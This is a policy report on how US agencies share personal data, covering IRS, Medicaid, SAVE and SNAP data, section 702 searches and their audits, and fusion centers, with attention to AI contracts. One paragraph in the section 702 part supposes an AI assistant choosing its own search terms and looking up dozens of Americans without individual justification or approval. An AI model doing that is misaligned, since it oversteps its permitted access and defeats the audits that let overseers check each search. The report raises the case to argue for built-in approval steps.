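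That order binds only the IRS, because the plaintiffs had not sued ICE or Homeland Security. In February 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts barred both from viewing, copying or acting on the addresses. *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE* (Sikes, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has argued this injunction hinders criminal enforcement. The First Circuit heard arguments in the government's appeal on October 7. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

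### Medicaid data and Homeland Security

States collect Medicaid records to decide who qualifies for public health coverage and to pay for care, and they send much of this data to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of HHS. From at least 2013, ICE had a policy against using the data for immigration enforcement. But in June 2025, HHS gave Homeland Security files on millions of people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE*. States sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria blocked HHS from sharing the data with ICE because the agencies had not properly explained the change in policy.

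The agencies then published explanations, and Chhabria allowed part of the sharing in December. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) relies mainly on an immigration statute under which agencies "shall" give Homeland Security information about noncitizens' identity and location on request. Chhabria also cited the Privacy Act's exception for law enforcement and the fact that the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. HHS therefore didn't need a routine use, and the judge didn't have to decide whether using the data to find people to deport was compatible with collecting it to pay for their health care.

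Chhabria called the agencies' explanations "hardly masterpieces" but accepted them as justification for sharing basic information. HHS could share the address, phone number, date of birth, Medicaid number, and citizenship and immigration status of people in the country unlawfully. It could not share medical details or anything about citizens and permanent residents. If HHS could not separate the permitted information from the rest, it had to withhold all of it. These limits applied to data from the 22 states that had sued. The court set no limits on what ICE could obtain in the other 28, according to the Bangor Daily News' *ICE using Medicaid to find immigrants* (2026).

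The government did not follow the order. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, July 2026) describes new court filings in the case, which showed that Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data about millions of people and that ICE had passed it to Palantir. The states had spent more than two months trying to get a clear answer about whether the data included citizens and permanent residents.

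Part of the difficulty is that "unlawfully present" is a legal judgment that health databases don't reliably record. On September 3 Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (2026). He was less sure about people in the Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals program, which shields some immigrants who arrived as children from deportation. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he told the states and the government to agree on the injunction's scope. Officials had been sharing data under a rule whose limits were still in dispute eight months after the judge wrote it.

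### Social Security data and the SAVE system

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) program originated in a 1986 law. Benefit offices used it to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for help. The offices generally needed an identifier from an immigration document, so the system provided little information about people born in the United States.

In the spring of 2025, Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security data. Officials could now search by Social Security number and upload long lists of names, and states could check their entire voter rolls. The Social Security Administration had collected the data to assign numbers and track earnings. Homeland Security announced the change in May but did not publish a revised system of records notice until October 31. The Social Security Administration published its own in November, so people could comment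 on the new use only after it had been running for months.

By early 2026, Homeland Security had checked about 49.5 million voter registrations and referred about 10,000, or roughly 0.02%, for investigation. Those figures don't show how many of the people referred were noncitizens. In Travis County, Texas, officials found that about a quarter of the 97 voters on a state list of potential noncitizens had already given the state's licensing agency proof of citizenship.

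The Social Security Administration's records are weak evidence of citizenship because they may show a person's status when they first applied for a number. Someone who became a citizen in 2010 may still appear as a noncitizen if they never reported the change. In 2006, the agency's inspector general estimated that its records misclassified about 3.3 million foreign-born citizens, or around 7% of them. SAVE can also check immigration records, which should catch many of these errors. But noncitizens make up such a small share of registered voters that even a low error rate can put many citizens on a list of suspected noncitizens.

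The League of Women Voters and others sued over the changes. In November 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan declined to suspend them while the case continued, but expressed doubts that the government had acted lawfully.

### Food-assistance data from the states

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 42 million people a month buy food. States run the program and hold the applications, while the federal government pays for the benefits. In May 2025 the agriculture department told states to hand over names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses going back to January 2020. The department relied on its power to inspect state records and on the information-silos order.

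In June, the department published a notice for a new national database. The routine uses included a common provision that lets an agency send records to law enforcement if the records indicate a possible violation of any law. Comments closed on July 23, and the department planned to start collecting data the next day, which left too little time to read hundreds of comments and redesign the database.

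More than 20 states refused and went to court. In October 2025, Judge Maxine Chesney barred the department from withholding their funds for refusing. The federal SNAP statute allows states to disclose applicants' information only for certain purposes, and Chesney found that the department's plans probably went beyond them. The department could not get around this limit with a routine use, because a routine use governs what a federal agency may disclose and doesn't remove a state's own duty of confidentiality.

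Other states complied, and in November 2025 Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said their data showed about 186,000 dead people receiving benefits and 500,000 people receiving them twice. The department did not publish its analysis at the time, so outsiders could not tell how many of the dead had stayed on the rolls for only a few weeks before the state learned of the death.

### The government's case for sharing

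The government loses a great deal of money because agencies lack information that other agencies hold. GAO put improper payments at about $162 billion in fiscal year 2024, most of them overpayments. Not all of this was fraud, and data sharing would not have prevented all of it. But the Treasury reported in January 2025 that access to the full federal file of death records had helped it prevent or recover more than $31 million in five months.

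This argument applies well to the EPA's contract records and reasonably well to food assistance. It applies much less to tax addresses, which ICE wanted for immigration cases. Officials have tried to connect the Medicaid transfer to benefits. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Is ICE undermining patient privacy by using Medicaid data* (2026) gives their rationale as finding people in the country unlawfully who "might be receiving benefits". But Medicaid lawfully pays hospitals for emergency care of some such people, so a name in the database doesn't imply fraud. ICE was also seeking addresses to enforce immigration law, whether or not the person had received benefits improperly.

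Officials also argue that sharing makes eligibility decisions more accurate, and it can if the second agency's records are better than the first's. SAVE may well catch noncitizens a state would have missed, but the Social Security data also introduces errors that the state's own records could correct. Travis County found the errors in its list because it compared the list with the state's licensing records before removing people.

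The government published many of these changes, invited comments and reported them as the Act requires. The CIA, for example, announced a new routine use for its parking records 30 days before the change was due to take effect. The notice was legal but gave little information about what the agency would disclose.

### When the limits worked

The public learned least where agencies didn't rely on routine uses. Agencies published no new routine use before the Medicaid transfer of June 2025, and journalists revealed the transfer. Publishing a system of records notice still gives opponents a document to challenge. States used the agriculture department's notice to show Judge Chesney that the department planned to use SNAP data more widely than the statute allowed.

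The compatibility test mattered much less, since none of the rulings in the tax, Medicaid and food-assistance cases depended on whether a routine use was compatible with the reason for collecting the data. Judge Kollar-Kotelly could check whether ICE had supplied an address and who had received the answers. Judge Chesney could compare the department's plans with a list of permitted purposes. A compatibility requirement gives a judge nothing as specific to check. An AI company that wants a court to enforce a limit would probably do better to name the permitted users and purposes than to require that uses be compatible with the contract.

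It also helped when the body holding the data wanted to protect it. The states had their own reasons to resist the agriculture department, and they had lawyers and standing to sue. The IRS, however, answers to the same president as ICE, and once it agreed to share, only outsiders were left to object. Even under the strictest statute, it took a lawsuit to discover that the IRS had not been reading the address field.

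Courts had more trouble with data that had already been shared. The D.C. Circuit recognized that unlawful disclosures of tax information would be difficult or impossible to remedy, according to FedScoop, and it left in place a requirement that the IRS give notice before sharing more. The government complained that the order impeded criminal investigations. The court replied that the government has "no legitimate interest" in investigations that violate the statute, according to Law&Crime.

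Nonprofits asked a New York court to stop HHS from sharing information about aid recipients with Homeland Security and other agencies. In September 2026, the judge refused because they had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. People in that position may have to wait for relief until an agency has acted on their data, when a court can do less to help them.

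The tax code at least lets a person claim $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure without proving a financial loss, unless the government shows that it misread the law in good faith. If all 47,289 people whose addresses the IRS disclosed won, the government would owe about $47 million. But they would first have to find out that their addresses were disclosed, and many may be reluctant to give a court their current address.

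## How does information from the military and intelligence agencies reach law enforcement?

The machine shop report originated in the Defense Department, whereas the tax, Medicaid and food-assistance disputes concerned records held by civilian agencies. The Defense Department must follow the Privacy Act and its own rules on helping police and handling information about Americans.

### What the Posse Comitatus Act leaves open

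The Posse Comitatus Act, the 1878 law cited in OpenAI's contract, makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" without express authority. Congress passed it when southern politicians wanted to stop federal troops from policing elections in their states. It covers the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, but not the Coast Guard or National Guard troops under a governor's command. The Act also doesn't apply to the CIA, which is a civilian agency, but a 1947 law denies the CIA police powers.

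Courts worked out much of what the Act means in cases that followed the 1973 occupation of Wounded Knee, South Dakota, by armed activists. During the siege, the military gave the FBI and US marshals vehicles, advice and aerial photographs. Judges disagreed about whether some of this help was legal, but the tests that later courts drew from these cases depend mostly on whether troops played a direct part in enforcing the law or exercised military power over civilians. Under these tests, soldiers can generally give a detective a file, but they can't arrest the suspect.

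### Lending information, equipment and expertise

In 1981 Congress wanted military help against drug smugglers, so it spelled out what the military may do for civilian police. The provisions are now sections 271 to 275 of title 10 of the US Code. They predate modern AI, so the last column of this table is inference:

| Section | What it says | How it might apply to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 271 | The military may give police information it collected in normal training or operations | Would cover most reports that analysts wrote with AI for a military purpose |
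| 272 | It may lend equipment and facilities | Might cover software the military owns, but a vendor's license could prohibit lending |
| 273 | It may train police and give expert advice | Might let analysts teach police to use a model |
| 274 | Its staff may operate equipment for certain purposes, such as tracking ships and aircraft | Probably wouldn't cover looking up a person for a city police department |
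| 275 | The Defense Department must keep troops from directly taking part in searches, arrests and similar activity | Might stop military analysts from investigating someone for the police |

Section 271 also requires the department to make sure, as far as national security allows, that intelligence relevant to civilian law enforcement reaches the right officials promptly. An officer who sent police the machine shop report could therefore say that Congress had encouraged it, although other laws, including the Privacy Act, would still apply.

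Section 271 covers information the military "collected", which may not include summaries that a model generates. There is little reason to exclude a summary that only repeats the shipping records. There is more reason if the model adds something, such as an 80% likelihood that the owner knew where the parts were going, because the military never collected that number. However, once an analyst puts the number in a report, it probably becomes intelligence that the department holds, and the duty to share would cover it.

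The rules are stricter if the police ask for something new. Defense Department Instruction 3025.21 does not let commanders create missions mainly to help police, and it generally bars troops from giving police direct help, such as surveillance of individuals. If the police asked an analyst to run the owner's name through the model, the analyst would probably have to refuse. But the instruction allows work whose main purpose is military, even if the police benefit from it, so an analyst with a genuine military reason to keep studying the owner could do so and share the results.

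### Executive Order 12333

OpenAI's contract also cites Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981. The order lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about US persons only in certain categories and under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. These categories include foreign intelligence and incidentally obtained information that may show a violation of federal, state, local or foreign law.

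Under Defense Department Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, an intelligence unit may collect information about an American if it needs the information for an authorized mission, and it should use the least intrusive means feasible. It usually has up to five years to decide whether the information qualifies for permanent retention, or up to 25 years for some information it picked up incidentally while collecting on people abroad. It may share what it keeps with a federal, state or local government body if it reasonably believes that body needs the information for lawful work. It should leave out the American's identity if recipients can understand the information without it.

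The rule on identities might have protected the owner of the machine shop. Military readers who wanted to understand the foreign company probably wouldn't have needed the name, so the analyst could have replaced it with "a US supplier" before filing the report. Homeland Security would then have had to ask for the name and explain why it needed it. But the rule protects people much less when the police are the intended readers, because a report about an unnamed supplier is of little use to them.

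Executive Order 12333 requires intelligence agencies to report certain possible federal crimes to the Attorney General. It also lets them help investigate foreign spying, international terrorism and international drug trafficking, and lend experts to other federal agencies. They may lend experts to local police only when lives are in danger, and a general counsel must approve each loan.

People investigated because of a tip may never learn where it came from. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on leads from sources that included intelligence intercepts, and told agents to hide where the leads came from by recreating the investigation from other evidence. A former agent described having state police find an excuse to stop a particular vehicle. If the city police stopped the machine shop owner's car in this way, the owner's lawyer would see a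 traffic stop and have no reason to ask about an AI model.

### The 2017 rules on raw NSA data

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications abroad. It used to filter out information about Americans that had no intelligence value before sharing what it collected under Executive Order 12333. In January 2017 the outgoing Obama administration released procedures that let other intelligence agencies receive the raw data and filter it themselves.

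To get the data, an agency must explain why it needs it and sign an agreement with the NSA. It has to train its staff, keep records of their searches and limit searches for Americans. It may use the data for foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but not to look for evidence in ordinary criminal cases. But if its analysts come across evidence of a crime, they may report it.

The case for the change was that specialists can spot an important message that an NSA analyst would discard. But the intelligence community includes branches of the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and Homeland Security, so the rules allow agencies with police powers to hold unfiltered messages. The rules also weaken any limit that applies only to the NSA, such as the exclusion in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. An intelligence office that the exclusion didn't cover could receive raw NSA data and analyze it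 with OpenAI's model.

No court reviews these procedures each year, so it is hard to tell how well agencies keep to the permitted purposes. Much more is known about similar data that the government collects under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

### How the FBI searches section 702 data

Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The government may not target Americans, but it collects their messages when they write to someone it has targeted. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data, usually once a year.

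The NSA, the CIA, the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI all receive unfiltered section 702 data. The FBI receives only data related to its own full national security investigations, which covered about 3.67% of targets in 2024, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). FBI staff can search this data for an American by name, phone number or email address. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily.

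Until 2024 the FBI, unlike the other three agencies, could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes. Congress has since banned searches made only for that purpose, with exceptions for threats to life and for legal duties such as giving evidence to defendants. The ban does not stop the FBI from passing on evidence of a crime that it finds during a proper search for foreign intelligence.

### What the FBI did wrong

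The Justice Department's National Security Division audits the FBI's searches. From about 2016 it found a growing number that broke the rules, and it attributed many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Some FBI staff searched for derogatory information about people without any specific reason to expect foreign intelligence about them. Staff could search for many people in one batch with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. The FBI's software also searched section 702 data unless the user opted out, and some staff didn't realize this.

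In October 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's procedures, as the Bureau applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The other three agencies already required staff to explain in writing why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence, but the FBI did not. The FBI began requiring a written justification in 2019, but let users pick one from a menu.

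The violations continued, with FBI staff running improper searches for people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent". A 2018 law had required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of crime, and the FBI had never applied for one. When the Justice Department reported that the FBI had run no crime-only searches for Americans in three months, the court said this "strains credulity".

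EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) summarizes an earlier inspector general's report, which found that FBI lawyers often disagreed with the FBI's auditors in the National Security Division over basic definitions in the rules. Poor communication between them also delayed reports of violations to the court.

### The reforms and the yearly counts

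The figures through 2024 in this table come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, and the last comes from the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*:

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for US persons | Main changes during the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Software excludes section 702 data by default; lawyers must approve large batch jobs; users must write their own justifications |
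| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials or lawyers must approve searches for politicians, journalists and religious groups; new annual training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers must approve all batch jobs; penalties for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Supervisors or lawyers must approve every search for a US person; auditors must check all of them; ban on crime-only searches |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The 2024 changes came from the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which also made many of the earlier ones law.

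Compliance also improved. Auditors judged that about 9.4% of the searches they reviewed in 2021 failed the legal standard, compared with 3.1% in 2022. In the year after April 2024, they reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 68, or 0.7%, failed the standard. Of those, 37 were typing errors, 13 left out filters that would have narrowed the search, and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. Another 59 searches broke other rules, mostly because the user hadn't obtained approval. The inspector general relied on the auditors' judgments without rechecking individual searches.

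The government has changed how it counts these searches. It first reported up to about 3.4 million for 2021, but later removed repeat searches for the same term, which reduced the figure to 2,964,643. The same change cut the 2022 total from about 204,000 to 119,383. The number of searches fell by more than 90% between those years under either method, so the new method doesn't explain the decline. The auditors counted repeats, which is how they could review 9,089 searches in a twelve-month period when the published totals were lower. The government's fact sheet labels its figures by calendar year, although the reporting periods run from December to November.

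The choice of starting year matters more. Most of the increase in 2021 came from batch jobs in one investigation into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure, so comparing later years with 2021 exaggerates how much the FBI's ordinary habits changed. Even so, the 2025 count was about 99% below the 2020 count.

The counts also depend on FBI staff labeling their searches correctly. Auditors found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches in 2021, and over 90% of these were searches for Americans that staff had labeled as not involving Americans. By 2024, auditors found this error in only about 0.6% of the searches they reviewed with that label.

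FBI searches of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose by about a third in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Because the previous count was so low, a few busy investigations or staff becoming less afraid to search could explain the increase. It doesn't show that violations increased.

### Did the FBI stop making useful searches?

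CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics of section 702 disagree about how to interpret the drop in the FBI's searches for Americans. The FBI is searching for fewer Americans, but it may have stopped some proper searches as well as improper ones. If auditors thought that about 90% of the searches they checked in 2021 met the standard, most of the searches the FBI has since stopped making were probably lawful.

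Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they worried about missing threats because of the paperwork, the constant audits and fear of discipline, which some staff called "FISA jail". The fear of discipline seems exaggerated. By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases under its new penalties and found negligence in six, and none of those employees had a second finding. One of them had labeled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a justification. None of the FBI employees investigators interviewed said they were personally reluctant to search.

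Many searches find nothing, so staff may have stopped running the ones that weren't worth filling out a form for. Nobody at the FBI, the National Security Division or the inspector general's office has analyzed the reasons for the decline.

### Section 702 in December 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after two short extensions, but surveillance under it continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court approvals stay in force until they run out, and that the surveillance court can still oversee them. The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026, for one year. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a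 court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

The main dispute is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search intelligence data for information about an American. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a 2019 appeals court opinion and a New York trial judge in December 2024 supported the argument for a warrant, but the surveillance court has rejected it.

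Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress takes office. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act early because he expects the next Congress to demand a very different law. Demand Progress's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter from 27 groups opposing the plan. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described the law as lapsed.

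### Why compliance improved

Section 702 has protections that most government data sharing lacks. A court reviews the rules, the FBI must record each search for information about an American, and the Justice Department must report to the court every violation it finds. But court review alone did not prevent violations. The court had reviewed the program since 2008 and kept approving it through the years with the worst violations, while ordering improvements.

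The records and reports made it possible to find the problem. The auditors work outside the FBI and receive its search logs every week. Once staff had to write down their reasons, auditors could check them without relying on memories months later. The court used the auditors' reports to press for changes, and Congress could demand more each time the law came up for renewal.

A change to a software setting probably did the most to reduce the number of searches. After the FBI stopped including section 702 data by default in mid-2021, the court saw a "precipitous decline" in searches for Americans and wrote that the new setting was the only apparent explanation. Requiring approval for batch jobs also worked well. Auditors had found tens of thousands of violations from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021, but only two searches that failed the standard after September 2023, when the FBI began requiring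 a lawyer's approval for every batch. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General didn't try to measure the effect of each reform because so many came within a few years, but it credited oversight with exposing the problems and leading to the reforms.

The improvement may not last. The inspector general could examine only one year under the new law. In 2025 the FBI moved its audit office, which had more than a dozen vacancies, into another division and eliminated the senior position that led it. The legal duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by April 20, 2026, although the inspector general recommended that the National Security Division continue the audits.

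The search logs also missed some searches. In August 2024 auditors learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system that let users pick out a person who had been in contact with a target and read their messages. The auditors concluded that using the filter counted as a new search and had to meet the legal standard. But the system hadn't recorded each use, so they couldn't check past uses. They thought most, but not necessarily all, had probably been proper.

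An AI assistant could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If an FBI agent asked it to explain a foreign target's network, it might choose its own search terms, look up dozens of Americans and return a single summary. The statute defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve this data, and it doesn't require a person to choose the terms. Under the auditors' reasoning about the filter, each lookup would probably count as a search and need its own justification and approval. The FBI would have to build the assistant to stop and ask for both.

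## How do fusion centers work, and what have investigators found?

In the machine shop case, Homeland Security sent the report on the foreign company to a fusion center, and an officer there passed it to the city police. States and cities began opening these centers around 2003, after the September 11 attacks exposed how little information agencies shared. There are now about 80, and most deal with ordinary crime as well as terrorism.

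### Who owns, staffs and pays for the centers

State and local governments own fusion centers and choose their directors. State police run many of them, and sheriffs or city police run others. Troopers, detectives and civilian analysts do most of the work, alongside a few federal employees. GAO's *Information Sharing*, an audit from November 2014, counted 288 federal staff at the centers in 2013. With 78 centers at the time of the audit, that averaged fewer than four per center. The FBI and Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) gave the most support, and both had national guidance on what their people should do there. ICE and CBP had no such guidance and generally let field managers decide whether to send someone.

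The centers are funded partly by state and local budgets and partly by Department of Homeland Security grants. A 2007 law requires the department to support them with staff, training and intelligence. The department can attach conditions to its money or withdraw its people, but it can't give orders to a center's director.

As a result, an I&A officer posted to a center must follow the Privacy Act and the procedures under Executive Order 12333, while a state trooper at the same center follows state law and the center's policy. Some centers also use private contractors. POGO, a government watchdog group, complained that a major Senate investigation in 2012 did not address how much the centers relied on contractors.

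### How a suspicious activity report travels

Much of what the centers handle starts with a patrol officer. Suppose an officer sees someone photographing the gates of a dam and writes a suspicious activity report. An analyst at the fusion center compares the report with a federal list of 16 behaviors that may precede an attack. Some are crimes, such as breaking into a secure site, but others, such as photography, are usually legal. The analyst also searches other databases and considers innocent explanations. If the behavior still seems "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime, and a link to terrorism looks possible, the analyst enters the report in a national system connected to the FBI's eGuardian database. Other centers can then find it, and the FBI's local terrorism task force decides whether to investigate.

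The center gets information back in several forms. The FBI may tell it what the bureau concluded about the photographer. I&A may use the report in a bulletin on threats to dams and send the bulletin to every center, where staff can forward it to police departments and companies that run dams.

Federal officials deliberately set a low threshold for suspicious activity reports. Legal behavior can precede an attack, as when some of the September 11 hijackers took flying lessons. But the low threshold also leads to reports on people who have done nothing. Police in Chico, California, reported Wiley Gill after noticing what they took to be a flight simulator game on his computer, and their report mentioned his conversion to Islam. Gill and four other Americans sued, arguing that the government should have required reasonable suspicion of a crime. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2019, accepting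 the government's view that the reports are tips, which officials may treat differently from finished criminal intelligence.

### What the Homeland Security Information Network carries

The Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) is the Department of Homeland Security's main system for sharing sensitive but unclassified information with outsiders, including state, local, tribal and foreign officials and private companies. Its functions include alerts, document sharing, web conferencing and incident management, according to teiss, a cybersecurity news site. TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* reports that the network also holds security plans for major events and details on persons of interest.

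HSIN divides its users into communities, each with its own membership rules. I&A manages the one for intelligence, HSIN-Intel, and posts its reports there. Members must be vetted intelligence professionals at a government agency with homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement duties, according to an internal inquiry attached to *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (Wainstein, 2024), a memo from I&A's head at the time. If Homeland Security posted the machine shop report there, analysts in every state could read it without asking for it or explaining why they wanted it.

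### Which rules apply, and where they stop

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires | After someone passes the information on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy Act | Federal agencies | Consent or an exception before disclosing a record | Generally doesn't cover state or local recipients |
| I&A's guidelines under Executive Order 12333 | I&A staff, including those at the centers | A reasonable belief that sharing will help the recipient's lawful work | Don't cover state or local recipients |
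| 28 CFR Part 23 | Operators of criminal intelligence databases that certain federal grants support | Reasonable suspicion that a person is involved in crime | Recipients must agree to similar procedures |
| The center's privacy policy | The center's staff | Varies by center | Depends on the center's agreements with its partners |
| State law | State and local agencies | Varies by state | Usually doesn't reach other states or federal agencies |

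28 CFR Part 23 is a Justice Department regulation that predates the fusion centers by more than two decades. Homeland Security expects the centers to follow it, and many do, whether or not they receive the grants it covers. Under the regulation, a database operator may store information about a person only if enough facts suggest a "reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable crime. The operator may not store anything about someone's political, religious or social views unless it relates directly to that crime. Operators must also log who receives the information, and delete an entry within five years unless they review it and find it still qualifies.

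Unlike the AI contracts described earlier, the regulation is meant to keep limits on information in place after it is shared. An operator may generally share an entry only with a law enforcement agency that needs it and agrees to handle it in a way consistent with the regulation.

But Part 23 covers entries in a criminal intelligence database, and much of what a center handles is in other forms. The government treats suspicious activity reports as tips, which don't need reasonable suspicion. An officer may also read a bulletin and forward it by email without entering anyone's name in a database.

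The owner of the machine shop could easily fall into this gap. I&A's staff could share the report only if they believed it would help the center with some lawful task, which is easy to believe of a report about smuggling. If the owner sold parts without knowing where they were going, the center probably couldn't enter the owner's name in a database under Part 23. Its officers could still forward the report to the city police, who might decide to watch the shop. The center's privacy policy might forbid forwarding it, but the center sets that policy itself and would have to enforce it against its own staff.

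### What the Senate found in 2012

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the most detailed outside study of the centers' work. Senator Tom Coburn, a Republican, led the two-year inquiry, and Carl Levin, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, signed the report with him. The investigators examined the draft intelligence reports that federal staff at the centers filed with Homeland Security between April 1, 2009, and April 30, 2010, and the department reviewers' comments on those drafts.

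Reviewers cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, or 31%. Many of these contained nothing useful. Reviewers stopped about 40 because the drafts might have violated people's civil liberties or privacy. One draft was about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others described American citizens speaking at mosques or talking to Muslim groups about parenting, according to Security Magazine. Another was about a leaflet that advised members of a motorcycle club to be polite if the police stopped them.

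The department published 386 unclassified reports from the same period, and only 94 had any connection to terrorism. Some of those repeated old press releases or news stories. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat, and they concluded that the centers had "not produced useful intelligence to support federal counterterrorism efforts" (quoted in Government Executive, 2012). They also called some of the information "shoddy" (FCW, *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers*, 2012).

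Homeland Security kept many of the cancelled drafts for a year or more. The Privacy Act generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans use their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement work. The investigators wrote only that the department might have broken the law. The department would have had trouble relying on the exception, because its own reviewers had already decided that some of these drafts had no proper purpose.

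The people who wrote the drafts often received about a week of training in reporting before they started. The investigators found no one who had faced a penalty for repeatedly filing useless or improper reports.

Homeland Security also couldn't tell the investigators exactly how much it had spent, estimating federal support for the centers since 2003 at between $289 million and $1.4 billion. Some centers had gone years without a physical office, according to Government Executive. San Diego's center had bought 55 flat-screen televisions for about $75,000, and officials said they used them partly to watch the news, which they called "open-source monitoring".

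A 2011 case shows how a mistake can gain authority as it moves between levels of government. The Illinois fusion center reported that hackers in Russia had broken into a local water system and destroyed a pump. I&A repeated the claim in its own report. The FBI then found that there had been no attack. The pump had failed on its own, and the login from Russia belonged to a contractor who had checked the system while traveling there months earlier. Anyone who saw both reports might have thought that two agencies had confirmed the story, although I&A was relying on the center.

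### The defense of the centers

Homeland Security called the Senate report out of date, inaccurate and misleading. The department complained that the investigators had focused on written reports and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials, according to Security Magazine.

The department's criticism of the scope was reasonable. Federal staff wrote the 610 draft reports mainly for federal readers. Centers also answer questions from detectives, link cases in different counties and warn local police about threats, and the Senate's sample captured little of that work. The drafts were also more than two years old when the Senate report came out. But Homeland Security had justified the centers to Congress chiefly as a defense against terrorism, so it was fair to check whether they contributed to that. The drafts' age also doesn't explain the spending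 estimates, which the department prepared for the investigators.

The leaders of the full Senate committee sided with the department, and within days the committee put out a statement denouncing its own subcommittee's report and crediting the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases," as Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union recounts. Homeland Security's favorite example was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which it said the centers had helped uncover (Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012)). The investigators had looked into that claim and agreed that Colorado's center had helped, but they could not confirm that its help was as important as the department suggested, or that the police needed a center to provide the same help.

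PolitiFact gave weight to the Senate findings because the inquiry was long, independent and bipartisan, but thought the objections made "sweeping generalizations difficult". It concluded that the government had increased intelligence sharing, but that there were serious doubts about how well the sharing worked. That conclusion still seems about right for 2012.

Later evidence was more favorable to the centers. In early January 2021, the head of the fusion center in Washington, D.C., grew alarmed by online threats about the certification of the presidential election. Centers around the country held a joint call on January 4 to compare what they were seeing. The department's inspector general found in 2022 that I&A's staff had identified similar threats but issued no intelligence report about them until after the attack on the Capitol. Some had hesitated because of criticism of I&A's work on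 protests in Portland the year before. The fusion centers worked as their founders had intended, although their warnings did not keep the crowd out of the Capitol.

### What auditors found afterward

GAO's 2014 audit was milder than the Senate report and narrower in scope. The centers had scored an average of about 92 out of 100 in Homeland Security's yearly assessment, but GAO said the score measures whether a center has policies and procedures, not whether its work makes anyone safer. All ten directors GAO interviewed found the assessment useful, though GAO warned that their views couldn't be generalized to all 78 centers.

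The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which hands out the grants, still could not reliably say how much federal money supported the centers, because states had wrongly labeled about $60 million of projects in 2012 as fusion center spending. GAO recommended that the agency check the states' reports. By May 2016 the agency had shown that it was doing so and telling states to correct mistakes, and GAO closed the recommendation.

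In a joint review published in 2017, the inspectors general for the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and the Justice Department found that unpredictable federal support had led fusion centers to focus on staying open rather than on improving.

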